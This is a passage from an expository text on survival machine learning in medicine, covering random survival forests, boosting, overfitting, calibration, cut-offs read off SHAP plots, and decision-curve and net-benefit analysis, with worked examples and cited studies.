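If another laboratory's method gives a reading of 374 instead of 340, the tree with the cut-off of 365 raises the patient's risk from 10% to 40%, but the average across the trees rises only from 20% to 30%. With 1,000 trees, the steps would be so small that the average risk would rise almost smoothly.

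The same averaging protects against changes in the data. If leaving out one patient moved the middle cut-off from 365 to 330, someone with a reading of 340 would again go from 10% to 40% in that tree and from 20% to 30% in the forest. In general, if one tree's prediction for a patient has a variance of σ² from one study to the next, and the predictions of two trees have a correlation of ρ, the average of B trees has a variance of

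ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B

Suppose the predictions of a single tree have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and the correlation between trees, ρ, is 0.3. Averaging three trees reduces the standard deviation to about 11 points, but adding more trees cannot reduce it below about 8, because the first term of the variance does not depend on B. Drawing predictors at random helps because it lowers ρ. All the bootstrap samples come from the same patients, so most of them may contain the same chance pattern, which averaging cannot remove.

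Ishwaran and colleagues also tried a forest that, at each split, drew one random cut-off for each candidate predictor instead of searching for the best one, then kept the predictor with the highest log-rank score. This forest did well on all their datasets and ran much faster. The exact cut-offs therefore matter much less in a forest than in a single tree.

### Faster splits, and splits on cure

Programs usually recalculate the log-rank test at every possible cut-off by going through all the times of death. This is slow when a registry has followed 100,000 patients for 20 years, so researchers often group the times into a few intervals or try only some of the cut-offs. Sverdrup, Yang and LeBlanc (2025), in *Efficient Log-Rank Updates for Random Survival Forests*, avoid most of this calculation by using each patient's log-rank score, which conditional inference trees also use.

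The scores of patients 1 to 3 in the six-patient example are −0.95, 0.05 and −0.95. They add up to −1.85, which equals the one death in that group minus the 2.85 expected. To move the cut-off past patient 4, the program only has to add that patient's score of 0.63. The variance has no such shortcut, so Sverdrup and colleagues approximate it from the expected deaths on the two sides, E₁ and E₂:

V ≈ 1 / (1/E₁ + 1/E₂)

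For the cut-off between 3 and 4, this gives 0.82 instead of 0.68, and a chi-square of 4.18 instead of 5.05. The cut-off that isolates patient 6 scores 4.35 and would be chosen if a minimum leaf size of two did not rule it out. Such reversals hardly matter in realistic samples. Over a large collection of datasets, the two versions differed in average error by about 0.00005. With 250,000 patients, 100 predictors and 500 times of death, one tree took 14 seconds instead of 57, but the faster version has no advantage with a few hundred patients.

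Ramos, Osses and Sinha (2026), in *Cure-Fraction Random Survival Forests*, changed the splitting rule to separate patients by their chance of cure. After some cancers, a share of patients are cured and the survival curve levels off. The log-rank test responds to differences in when patients die as well as in how many are cured. Ramos and colleagues simulated 1,600 patients with two predictors, one that affected only the chance of cure and one that affected only how soon the uncured had the event. The log-rank tree split on the timing predictor, and the chance of cure in its two groups differed by only 0.002. Their own tree, which compared the heights of the survival curves late in follow-up, split on the cure predictor, and the difference was 0.214.

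A doctor deciding whether a patient needs more treatment after surgery may care more about cure than about timing. But the method needs long follow-up, because if many uncured patients are still alive when the study ends, the height of the survival curve overstates the share who are cured. Ramos and colleagues therefore reject a split unless both groups have enough patients under observation late in follow-up.

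### Boosting on survival data

Ridgeway (2007), in *Generalized Boosted Models*, a guide to a widely used program, describes boosting for the Cox model. Every patient starts with a score of 0, which means that all have the same hazard. The program works out how far each patient's outcome is from what the current scores predict, fits a small tree to these differences, and adds a fraction of the tree's predictions to the scores. It then recalculates the differences and fits the next tree. *Clinical Utility Gains from Incorporating Comorbidity and Geographic Location Information* (2022), a study of heart disease risk, gives the same formula for the difference z:

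zᵢ = δᵢ − Σⱼ exp(Fᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Fₖ)

Here δᵢ is 1 if patient i died and 0 otherwise, and F is the current score. The sum over j covers the deaths up to the end of patient i's follow-up, and the sum over k covers everyone under observation at the time of each of those deaths. The result is observed deaths minus expected deaths.

In the first round, the differences are the log-rank scores. For patients 1 to 6 they are −0.95, 0.05, −0.95, 0.63, 0.38 and 0.83. The one-split tree that fits them best separates patients 1 to 3, whose average is −0.62, from patients 4 to 6, whose average is 0.62. (Ridgeway's program refines these leaf values with a further calculation.) Adding a tenth of each average gives patients 1 to 3 a score of −0.06 and patients 4 to 6 a score of 0.06, a hazard ratio of 1.13 between the groups. Patient 6 now has a slightly higher expected risk, so his difference falls from 0.833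 to 0.823. The second tree is fitted to the updated differences.

The fraction is called the learning rate. Ridgeway recommends a rate between 0.001 and 0.01, which usually requires 3,000 to 10,000 trees. As in a forest, thousands of slightly different cut-offs add up to a nearly smooth curve. If each tree has only one split, the model cannot represent interactions between predictors, because every tree depends on a single measurement.

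A boosted model fits the development data more and more closely as it gains trees, whereas adding trees to a forest only stabilizes its average. scikit-survival's guide *Gradient Boosted Models* uses data from 198 people with breast cancer, with a quarter kept for testing. The C-index on the test patients rises quickly with the first trees and then starts to fall. It was 0.765 for a model with 100 one-split trees and a learning rate of 1, and 0.715 for a model with a learning rate of 0.1 that stopped early at 80 trees. With about 50 test patients, the difference may well be due to chance. Ridgeway advises choosing the number of trees by cross-validation, which did best on average over 13 datasets.

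A boosted score gives only a ranking, so researchers need an extra step to obtain probabilities. In *Multimodal Survival Modeling and Fairness-Aware Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of five-year survival with breast cancer, they estimated the baseline cumulative hazard H₀(t) from the training data and calculated each woman's chance of survival as

S(t) = exp(−H₀(t) × exp(F))

This assumes, as the Cox model does, that a patient's hazard is a fixed multiple of the baseline at all times. A forest does not need this assumption because each leaf has its own curve.

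### A nearly perfect fit to the development data

A doctor cannot read 1,000 trees, so the case for a forest depends on how well it predicts. Its fit to the development data overstates how well it will predict for new patients, because each patient helped to grow about 63% of the trees. When those trees are fully grown, the prediction for a patient who died comes from a small leaf that includes that death.

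Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, began with a random forest that predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant. Its area under the curve was close to 1 on the development data and lower but still competitive on test data. Their maps of predicted risk showed small peaks around individual patients who had had the outcome. New patients seldom fall exactly on a peak, so the peaks do little harm to how the model ranks them. The gap between development and test performance can be much larger in a weak model. In *Identifying Predictors of Inpatient Verbal Aggression in a Forensic Psychiatric Setting*, a forest of 15,000 trees had an area under the curve of 0.94 on the patients used to build it, but 0.60 on out-of-bag predictions, not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing.

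To make an out-of-bag prediction for a patient, the program averages only the trees grown without that patient's data, about 370 in a forest of 1,000. Comparing these predictions with what happened gives an error rate without setting any patients aside. Ishwaran and colleagues define this error as 1 minus the C-index. Janitza and Hornung (2018), in *On the overestimation of random forest's out-of-bag error*, found that out-of-bag error can be too high for yes/no outcomes, especially with few patients and many predictors.

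More often, the out-of-bag error is too optimistic, because it doesn't account for steps taken outside the forest. In *Integrative Prognostic Modeling of Breast Cancer Survival*, Amevor, Kubuafor and colleagues (2025) grew a forest on 1,867 patients after using the same patients' survival to pick the leading genes. Through the choice of genes, each patient's outcome influenced even the trees that left that patient out. The out-of-bag error was 33.7%, a C-index of 0.66, yet the paper also reports an area under the curve of 0.88 at three years. The two measures seldom differ by this much. Amevor and colleagues label the 0.88 an out-of-bag estimate, but it looks more like a result from patients who were used to grow the trees.

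Searching for the best settings has the same effect. *Chorionic Gonadotropin Beta 7 is a marker of immune evasion in cancer* tried 10,608 combinations of settings and kept the forest with the lowest error on both the out-of-bag patients and the 30% held back for testing, so neither figure is a fair estimate of the error in new patients. *Survival analysis using machine learning in transplantation* (Garcia-Lopez, Jiménez-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial with simulated kidney transplants, also chose settings by their C-index on the test data. With eight combinations and 3,000 test patients this probably made little difference, but readers may copy the code for much smaller studies.

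### Risks for individual patients

Random survival forests can rank patients well by risk but estimate the risks themselves poorly. In *Comparison of the Cox proportional hazards model and Random Survival Forest algorithm*, Graf, Todd and Baksh (2025) simulated clinical trials of 100 to 400 patients. Forests usually had the higher C-index, but their predictions covered too narrow a range, so they underestimated risk for high-risk patients and overestimated it for low-risk patients.

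In the pre-eclampsia simulations described earlier, forests of shallow trees had the same fault, and forests of deep trees had the opposite one. Leaf size probably explains much of this. Graf and colleagues required at least 15 patients in a leaf, which is a large share of a study of 100, and leaves that large pull every prediction towards the average. Barreñada and colleagues, who mapped the peaks that very small leaves produce, advise against fully grown trees for estimating probabilities. The C-index, which Graf and colleagues used to choose the leaf size, does not reveal either fault because it does not measure calibration. The integrated Brier score is a better guide.

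When few patients die, some researchers give the deaths extra weight, or copy them, so that deaths and survivors count equally in training. This makes calibration worse, although the researchers may not realise it. If one patient in ten dies and each death counts nine times, a leaf with a true risk of 10% will predict 50%. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2025) found in *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* that the uncorrected models were calibrated at least as well as the corrected ones in every simulated setting. The corrections inflated the predicted risks, and adjusting the predictions afterwards did not always repair them.

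### Variable importance and SHAP plots

A forest has too many trees to read, so researchers summarise which predictors it relies on. Ishwaran and colleagues measure a predictor's importance by sending the out-of-bag patients down the trees again, but choosing a side at random wherever a tree splits on that predictor. The importance is the resulting increase in error. In a breast cancer dataset, the number of affected lymph nodes had an importance of 0.037, meaning that the forest put about four more of every 100 usable pairs of patients in the wrong order. Age had an importance of 0.021 and tumour size −0.002. When they added 100 columns of random numbers, the average importance of these columns was about 0.001.

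The figure for tumour size does not show that size is irrelevant to survival. If two predictors carry much the same information, as size and lymph nodes may to some extent, the forest can rely mainly on one of them. Ishwaran and colleagues warn that importance also does not measure how much accuracy would be lost by growing a new forest without the predictor, because a related predictor could then take its place.

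SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides a single patient's prediction among the predictors. If the average predicted risk is 20% and one patient's is 35%, SHAP might divide the 15-point difference into +10 for the enzyme, +8 for age and −3 for sodium. A SHAP plot shows one predictor's contribution for every patient against that predictor's value. SHAP describes the model, including any chance patterns the model has fitted, and does not show what would happen if a doctor changed the enzyme level.

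### Cut-offs read off a plot

Researchers may be tempted to turn either kind of summary back into cut-offs. One example is *Interpretable Machine Learning Prognostic Model Integrating Inflammatory-Nutritional Biomarkers for Post-Prostatectomy Biochemical Recurrence*, a study of men whose prostate cancer might return after surgery. The researchers grew a survival forest and drew a smooth curve through the SHAP values of each blood index. They took the point where each curve crossed zero as a "clinical cutoff", divided the men at that point, and compared the groups with Kaplan–Meier curves and log-rank tests.

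Zero on a SHAP plot means an average contribution among the patients used for comparison, so the point where the values cross zero depends on who those patients are. In the three-tree example, the enzyme is the only predictor, and its SHAP value is the patient's predicted risk minus the average. If a quarter of the patients are in each row of the table, the average risk is 25%, the values are −15, −5, 5 and 15 points, and they cross zero at 365. If a hospital with sicker patients uses the same three trees and has 10%, 10%, 30% and 50% of its patients in the four rows, the average is 32%, the first three values are negative, and the crossing moves to 420. Giannoni and colleagues compared published cut-offs for oxygen uptake and found that they also depended on the average patient.

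The crossing point may be less biased than the cut-off with the minimum P-value, because researchers do not choose it to give the sharpest separation. But the curve still depends on the patients' outcomes, so a log-rank test on the same patients gives a P-value calculated as if the cut-off had been chosen in advance.

*Interpretable Machine Learning Model for Survival Prediction in Pediatric Adrenocortical Tumors* used a boosted model's SHAP values for tumour volume to find the volume that best separated high-risk from low-risk children. The researchers repeated the search in 500 bootstrap samples, refitting the model each time, which gives a fair picture of how much the cut-off varies. Even a stable cut-off would not prove that risk jumps there, as the oxygen uptake simulations showed.

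A plot can also show that no single cut-off is adequate. Ishwaran and colleagues grew a forest on 15,586 patients who had had heart bypass surgery and plotted predicted five-year survival against body mass index. Survival rose with body mass index up to about 25 and then began to fall, but the curve was much straighter among patients with healthy kidneys. They concluded that the poor survival of thin patients probably reflected kidney disease rather than low weight. A cut-off at 25, where the curve turned, would have hidden this more useful finding.

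### Risk groups cut from the model's score

Researchers also divide a forest's score into "high" and "low" risk. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning prognostication of gastroenteropancreatic neuroendocrine tumors*, studied 337 patients in Xi'an with tumours of the digestive system. Their best model was Extra Trees, a forest variant that picks its cut-offs largely at random. They then searched the scores of the 236 training patients for the cut-off that best separated the two risk groups, which was 8.989. This cut-off was therefore still chosen from the data, though it applies to the model's score instead of a blood test.

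Fan and colleagues applied this cut-off unchanged to 101 test patients, and the high-risk group had 8.93 times the hazard of the low-risk group. The search did not inflate this figure, because it did not use the test patients. But only 17 test patients died, and the confidence interval runs from 3.35 to 23.84. When the researchers repeated the search in bootstrap samples, the interval for the cut-off ran from 8.227 to 10.909, so patients with scores in that range could fall into either group. The scores themselves are also uncertain, partly because the training set had 41 deaths for 46 candidate predictors.

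A cut-off chosen from a forest's training scores may also put too many or too few new patients in the high-risk group, because a forest that has fitted its training patients closely gives them more extreme scores than it gives new patients. Searching out-of-bag scores instead would avoid this.

Dividing patients into more groups leaves less evidence for each one. *Risk stratification in neuroblastoma patients through machine learning* describes a survival forest that sorted patients with this childhood cancer into low, intermediate and high risk. In the test parts of the original data, survival did not differ significantly between the low and intermediate groups (p = 0.48, with 39 and 43 patients). In an independent group of 22 patients, only two of them high-risk, the p-value was 0.12. The C-index there was 0.934, but this is weak evidence with so few patients. The low and intermediate groups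 may really be one group.

Dividing patients into two groups can also make a weak model look useful. In the study of verbal aggression, researchers used the Youden index to choose 0.23 as the best cut-off for the out-of-bag predicted probabilities, and 74% of the resulting predictions were correct. Only 12% of the patients were aggressive, so predicting no aggression for everyone would have been correct 88% of the time. Garcia-Lopez and colleagues reported an accuracy of 89.67% for their simulated transplants, but about 89.8% of the test patients lost the graft, so predicting graft loss for everyone would have been as accurate.

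*A multi-omics integrative analyses reveals CYBB-mediated apoptotic and immune dysregulation*, a study of lymphoma, handled the problem more carefully. It found the best cut-off in the training patients and applied it to other groups without searching again. It called the results exploratory because the P-values had not been corrected, and where possible it based its formal conclusions on the score without a cut-off.

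## Choosing the level of risk at which to act

A tree or forest can predict a patient's risk of death, but doctors still need to decide how high that risk must be before they intervene. Researchers often choose this threshold the way they choose other cut-offs, by using a measure such as the Youden index to find the score that best separates patients who died from those who survived. This method ignores what happens to patients above and below the threshold. A sensible threshold depends on how much intervening harms patients who would have survived anyway and how much it benefits patients who would otherwise have died.

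Call the harm H and the benefit B, and suppose the patient's risk of death is p. Intervening is worthwhile on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when

p = H / (H + B)

and this value is the risk threshold. If missing a death is nine times as bad as an unnecessary intervention, H is 1 and B is 9, so the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. Among ten patients with a risk of exactly 10%, intervening would help one and harm nine, and the benefit would just balance the harm.

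The 6% threshold for ovarian tumours comes from the same formula. Wynants and colleagues put the chance of death or serious illness at 95% if doctors miss a cancer, 15% if they find and treat it, and 5% if they operate unnecessarily on a benign tumour. The benefit of treating a cancer is therefore 80 percentage points and the harm of an unnecessary operation is 5, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

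The benefit depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that prevents one heart attack in ten but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. The drug is worth giving only to patients with at least a 10% risk of a heart attack. If it prevented one in five, the threshold would fall to 5%. The threshold for a model that predicts death therefore depends on the decision being made. A risk of 30% may justify a conversation about the patient's wishes but not a dangerous operation. Sometimes a high risk is a reason not to treat, as when surgery meant only to relieve symptoms would take up much of the time a patient has left.

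### Net benefit

Net benefit uses the threshold to score a tool's decisions:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the risk threshold. True positives (TP) are patients above the threshold who die, and false positives (FP) are those above it who survive. The last term is the odds at the threshold. At a threshold of 10% the odds are 1/9, so nine unnecessary interventions cancel out one correctly predicted death.

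Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients die. At a threshold of 10%, a tool flags 400 patients, of whom 170 die and 230 survive. Its net benefit is 0.170 − 0.230/9, or 0.144. Intervening on everyone would reach all 200 patients who die but would also mean 800 unnecessary interventions, for a net benefit of 0.200 − 0.800/9, or 0.111. Intervening on nobody has a net benefit of 0.

A net benefit of 0.144 is equivalent to intervening on 144 of every 1,000 patients, all of whom would have died, and on nobody else. The tool's advantage over treating everyone is easier to picture as interventions avoided. For every 1,000 patients, using the tool spares 570 survivors an unnecessary intervention but misses 30 deaths, which count as much as 270 unnecessary interventions. The net gain is therefore equivalent to 300 fewer unnecessary interventions.

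Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, proves that a tool beats treating nobody exactly when the death rate among flagged patients is above the threshold, and beats treating everyone exactly when the death rate among unflagged patients is below it. In the example, 42.5% of the flagged patients died and 5% of the others did, so at a threshold of 10% the tool beats both treating nobody and treating everyone.

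### Decision curves

Doctors rarely agree on a single threshold. A decision curve, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, along with the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating nobody. Net benefit is recalculated at each threshold because the group of flagged patients and the weight given to false positives both change. Here is the same invented tool at five thresholds.

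| Risk threshold | Patients flagged | Deaths among them | Net benefit of the tool | Net benefit of treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 850 | 196 | 0.183 | 0.184 |
| 5% | 600 | 185 | 0.163 | 0.158 |
| 10% | 400 | 170 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| 20% | 240 | 148 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 40% | 160 | 124 | 0.100 | −0.333 |

At 2%, treating everyone is slightly better, because 4 of the 150 patients below the threshold die, and a 2.7% risk is high enough to treat. At 20%, the average risk in this group, treating everyone is no better than treating nobody, and above that it does more harm than good.

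When some patients are censored, researchers use a Kaplan–Meier curve to estimate the share of flagged patients who die. A single tree predicts only as many different risks as it has leaves, so if the leaves have risks of 4%, 15% and 60%, every threshold between 5% and 15% flags the same patients.

Researchers should settle the range of thresholds before they look at the decision curve. In their example of biopsies for prostate cancer, Vickers and colleagues stop at 20%, because they think it unreasonable to demand a higher risk of aggressive cancer before accepting a biopsy. They call choosing the best threshold from the curve a common and fundamental misunderstanding. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* did something similar. It defined the reasonable thresholds as those at which the model's curve lay above both default strategies, then took the optimum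 from the Youden index. Under that definition, almost any model would be useful at every reasonable threshold, because the thresholds at which it isn't useful are excluded.

Decision curves from real data often show small gains. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) compared random survival forests with other methods on several datasets. On data from the Framingham heart study, the forest's net benefit for five-year predictions peaked at about 0.020, equivalent to 20 net true positives per 1,000 patients. On an American cancer registry, the curves for all the methods were similar and stayed above both defaults up to a threshold of about 50%. On two smaller datasets, the predictions were of little use for decisions.

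A small gain may not justify the trouble of using the tool. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients a doctor would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect. If a tool needs an unpleasant scan and the doctor would test 50 patients, the harm of testing is 1/50, or 0.020. Subtracting this from the invented tool's advantage of 0.033 at the 10% threshold leaves 0.013.

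### Three mistaken beliefs about thresholds

Wynants and colleagues argue against three beliefs, one of which is that risk groups are more useful than the risks themselves. A rule may class a woman with a 30% risk of cancer as "low-risk", but she and her doctor might decide differently if they knew the figure. Couples who have trouble conceiving can likewise use an estimate of their chances without being sorted into groups. Wynants and colleagues make an exception for emergencies, where there is little time to deliberate and a risk group tied to a recommendation helps.

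A statistician cannot calculate the best threshold from the data alone, because it also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Choosing the threshold that minimises errors means counting a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad. In the data for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, 41% of the women had cancer, and the threshold that misclassified the fewest was 31%. Compared with the 6% threshold, it raises the share of benign tumours correctly identified from 61% to 85%, but lowers the share of cancers found from 98% to 88%. For every 1,000 women, that means about 142 fewer unnecessary operations and 41 more missed cancers. Wynants and colleagues count one missed cancer as equal to 16 unnecessary operations, so avoiding 142 operations makes up for only about nine of the 41 missed cancers.

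The Youden index also has a hidden assumption. According to Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, maximising it implies that the best threshold is the average risk in the data. In the invented group, the average risk is 20%, and using it as the threshold treats missing a death as only four times as bad as an unnecessary intervention. In a hospital with sicker patients, the implied threshold would be higher, although a missed death would be just as bad there.

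The threshold is chosen separately from the model, because doctors can use one model for several decisions and guidelines change. In 2013 American heart associations lowered the risk at which they recommended preventive treatment, and another national panel later raised it. A model's sensitivity depends on the threshold. ADNEX detects 98% of cancers at a threshold of 6% and 76% at 50%, so a paper that gives a sensitivity without a threshold is incomplete.

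### Patients who weigh the harms differently

The threshold can also vary from patient to patient. Vickers and colleagues describe a man with school-age children who wants above all to catch any dangerous cancer early, and an older man who dislikes invasive procedures. The first might want a biopsy at a risk of 5%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The second might wait until the risk was 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer only four times as bad.

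If a model has the highest net benefit at every reasonable threshold, a doctor can use it without first finding out which kind of patient she is treating. It is the best guide for both men, and each can compare his predicted risk with his own threshold. In the biopsy example, the model was better than the alternatives except at thresholds below 2% or 3%. At a threshold of 10%, using it was equivalent to avoiding about 40 biopsies per 100 men without missing any aggressive cancers. If the curves cross within the reasonable range, the model is the best guide for only some patients.

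*Development and Temporal External Validation of a Parsimonious, Interpretable Machine Learning Model*, a study of six-month mortality in care homes, leaves each home to set thresholds according to its resources, its capacity for palliative care and the preferences of residents and families. These differences between homes are an argument for giving doctors a calibrated probability.

### Too few beds or staff

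Net benefit assumes doctors can act on every patient above the threshold. Suppose the team using the invented tool can see only 160 of the 400 patients it flags. If they choose the patients with the highest predicted risks, 124 of the 160 would die, and net benefit falls from 0.144 to 0.120. If they see patients in order of arrival, about 68 of the 160 would die, and net benefit falls to 0.058.

Choosing the 160 patients at highest risk has the same effect as raising the threshold to 40%. But the weight of a false positive should stay at 1/9, because a shortage of staff does not make a missed death less serious. Using the odds at 40% would give 0.100, which understates what the team achieves. Wynants and colleagues point out that unnecessary referrals do more harm where waiting lists are long, because they delay care for people who need it, which is a reason to change H itself.

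*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) defines realized net benefit as the benefit that remains when resources are limited. In one example, a hypothetical model recommends patients for intensive care when only three beds are free. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false positive then carries a heavier penalty.

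Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, studied such limits at Stanford Hospital. They built a boosted-tree model of death within a year from 97,683 admissions. The hospital planned to offer patients the model flagged advance care planning, a conversation in which they record what treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. An experienced palliative care nurse read the charts of 178 patients without seeing the predictions and judged whether death within a year would surprise her. The model's area under the curve against her answers was 0.86.

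Jung and colleagues used a randomized trial of palliative care consultations to value the outcomes in dollars. An appropriate conversation saved $8,472 and an unnecessary one cost $3,324. With these figures, the formula gives a threshold of 28% for the probability that the nurse would think the conversation appropriate. They simulated 5,000 days with an average of 9.4 admissions a day, and expressed each result as a share of the best case, in which every correct alert led to a conversation.

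| Situation | Share of the best case |
|---|---|
| Staff can hold one conversation a day | just under 50% |
| A conversation takes two days on average to complete | about 75% |
| A conversation takes four days on average to complete | 62.5% |
| Three conversations a day, two days each, 10% of patients unsuitable for other reasons | about 65% |
| The same, with half the missed patients seen after discharge | 76% |

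Many patients went home before a conversation could take place, because 57% of stays lasted three days or less. A follow-up service that reached half of the missed patients did more good than one extra conversation a day in hospital, whatever the starting capacity. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that dollars are a poor measure of whether patients receive the care they want. The results also depend on one nurse's judgement of 178 charts. The percentages would differ at other hospitals, but the model's accuracy was the same in every row of the table.

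### A simulation of end-of-life alerts

The Stanford study compared the alerts with holding no conversations. But doctors already have these conversations with many dying patients, and an alert about one of those patients adds nothing. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* (Taseen and Ethier, 2021) took this into account at two hospital sites in Sherbrooke, Quebec.

Researchers grew three random forests to predict death within a year of admission, using 122,860 hospital stays from 2011 to 2016. The largest had 244 predictors, including diagnoses, and the others had 12 and 4. The researchers also adapted mHOMR, a published model from Ontario with nine predictors. They tested all four models on 22,034 stays that began between July 2017 and June 2018. They left out patients admitted in the year in between because many of those patients' one-year outcomes would not yet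 have been known when the test began.

In the simulation, the system issued an alert overnight for any newly admitted patient above the risk threshold. Taseen and Ethier chose the threshold based on workload, so that 10% of stays led to an alert, or about six a day. For the largest forest, that threshold was a predicted risk of 48%. A much lower threshold would have matched patients' wishes better. Among those whose wishes were on record, most did not want resuscitation once their predicted risk passed 10% to 15%, but a threshold that low would have triggered alerts for more than half of all admissions.

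The measure of success was a code status order, which records whether a patient wants resuscitation. Doctors had written an order in 2,599 of the 3,773 stays (69%) by patients who died within a year. The simulation assumed that every alert would lead to an order and that doctors would otherwise act as they had.

Taseen and Ethier used doctors' orders to infer how they weighed the benefits against the time spent. Doctors had written 2,599 orders for patients who died within the year and 5,049 for patients who did not, which suggested that they considered a missed conversation 1.9 times as bad as an unnecessary one. With this weight, usual care has a net benefit of zero.

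| Model | Area under the curve | Increase in dying patients with an order (percentage points) | Alerts per extra order for a dying patient | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, 244 predictors | 0.85 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 0.0099 |
| Forest, 12 predictors | 0.80 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 0.0020 |
| mHOMR, 9 predictors | 0.79 | 5.5 | 10.7 | −0.0011 |
| Forest, 4 predictors | 0.77 | 5.4 | 10.9 | −0.0025 |

The 12-predictor forest and mHOMR ranked patients almost equally well, but only the forest did better than usual care. Results differed even more between the two sites. The smallest forest had an area under the curve of 0.77 at both, but it needed 8.8 alerts for each extra order at one site and 114 at the other. At the second site, doctors already wrote orders for most dying patients, and only 4 of the forest's 456 alerts identified a dying patient without one.

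Whether two of the models were worse than usual care depends heavily on the figure of 1.9. That figure comes from the average patient who received an order, whereas a threshold is the risk at which a doctor is undecided. A doctor who acts at any risk above 10% will also see many patients at 50% or 80%, so the average risk of the patients she acts on will make her look much more reluctant than she is. By the study's counts, all four models would do better than usual care if a missed conversation were at least two and a half times as bad as an unnecessary one, and the largest forest would still come first.

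Assuming that every alert works makes all four look better than they would be on a ward, where doctors ignore some alerts. A code status order also shows only that someone recorded the patient's wishes, not that the conversation was good. Taseen and Ethier intended the simulation to help a hospital decide whether to run a trial.

### Objections to net benefit

Critics can fairly ask whose values the threshold represents. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary unless the threshold reflects real harms and benefits, and Wynants and colleagues note that doctors' judgements tend to differ from patients'. The usual reply is that a decision curve covers a range of thresholds, so nobody has to agree on one, but the right people still have to set the range. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues report a range of 5% to 40%, which came from discussions with clinicians in several countries,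 but patients might have chosen a different one.

Net benefit also gives every true positive the same value. This is a serious simplification for a model that predicts death, because the patients at highest risk may be beyond help. An intensive care bed might help a patient with a 30% risk of death more than one with a 95% risk. Vickers and colleagues mention a version of the method for models that predict how much a patient would gain from treatment, but building such a model usually requires data from a randomized trial.

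Another criticism of net benefit is that it penalises a model for poor calibration even if the model ranks patients well. If the invented tool halved every predicted risk, then at a threshold of 5% it would flag only the 400 patients whose real risk was at least 10%, and its net benefit would fall from 0.163 to 0.158, the same as treating everyone. Hoessly shows that underestimated risks tend to make a model worse than treating everyone at low thresholds, while overestimated risks tend to make it worse than treating nobody at high ones.

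It is fair to penalise a model for predicting the wrong risks, because doctors would act on them. This matters for forests and boosted trees trained with extra weight on deaths. If each death counted nine times in training, a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to a real risk of about 1.2%, and a doctor using a 10% threshold would treat many people unnecessarily. Recalibrating the model may remove much of the penalty.

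*Decision curve analysis revisited* objects that the size of a difference between two models depends on whether researchers count benefits among treated or untreated patients. In the invented example, the same advantage at a 10% risk threshold is, per 1,000 patients, either 33 true positives or 300 unnecessary interventions avoided. The same model is better either way, but readers may find 300 more impressive than 33, so researchers should state which measure they are reporting.

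Some researchers prefer the Brier score, which needs no threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that the Brier score is in effect rescaled net benefit averaged over all possible thresholds. The score therefore gives weight to thresholds such as 90% that no doctor would use for a life-saving treatment. The paper proposes averaging over only the relevant range, for example 5% to 20%, which still gives a single number. Trees grown to minimise the integrated Brier score have the same weakness, since a split that matters only at a risk of 70% can improve the score without changing anyone's treatment.

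There is less agreement about how to treat chance. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected benefit whether or not the difference is statistically significant, just as a commuter should take a bus route that has averaged 30 minutes over one that has averaged 35. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty, for instance with bootstrap bands around the curve. Both are reasonable, because choosing between two tools today is a different problem from deciding whether to collect more data first, and Vickers and colleagues accept that confidence intervals can help with the second. In a study of 100 patients, the invented tool's advantage over treating everyone would be about three true positives, and four more missed deaths would reverse it. If the tool had been developed on those same patients, its net benefit would probably be overestimated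 as well.

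## Testing the tool on the hospital's own data

Researchers who have grown a tree or a forest on one hospital's records need to know how well it will predict for that hospital's next patients. The easiest way to estimate this is to calculate its C-index, calibration or net benefit on the development data. Statisticians call the result apparent performance, and it is nearly always better than the model's performance in new patients. Internal validation estimates the size of this difference using only the patients the researchers already have.

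Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, measured how much a model's performance is overstated when it is tested on the same patients used to build it. They used the records of 20,207 injured patients from the CRASH-2 trial, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. They drew samples of 200 to 10,000 patients and built a regression model on each, using four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten columns of random numbers. A model built on all the patients had an area under the curve of 0.815. When models built on small samples were tested on those same samples, the figure was usually higher, and it ranged from 0.7 to almost 1. In very large samples the overstatement disappeared.

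More flexible methods usually have a larger excess, so comparing methods on the development data favours the most flexible one. Rao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Construction of a prognostic model using lactylation-related genes*, predicted five-year survival with glioblastoma from the activity of eight genes. They trained three models on 153 patients and tested them on a separate public dataset. (LASSO is a form of regression that shrinks the weights and drops some predictors altogether.)

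| Area under the curve | Training patients | Separate patients | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.967 | 0.800 | 0.167 |
| LASSO | 0.804 | 0.733 | 0.071 |
| Cox model | 0.798 | 0.667 | 0.131 |

The forest still ranked first, but its lead over the LASSO shrank from 0.163 to 0.067. Differences between the two groups of patients may explain part of each fall. The figures are also uncertain because few of the 153 patients would have lived for five years. At most 6% of people with glioblastoma do, which would be about nine patients.

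### One random split

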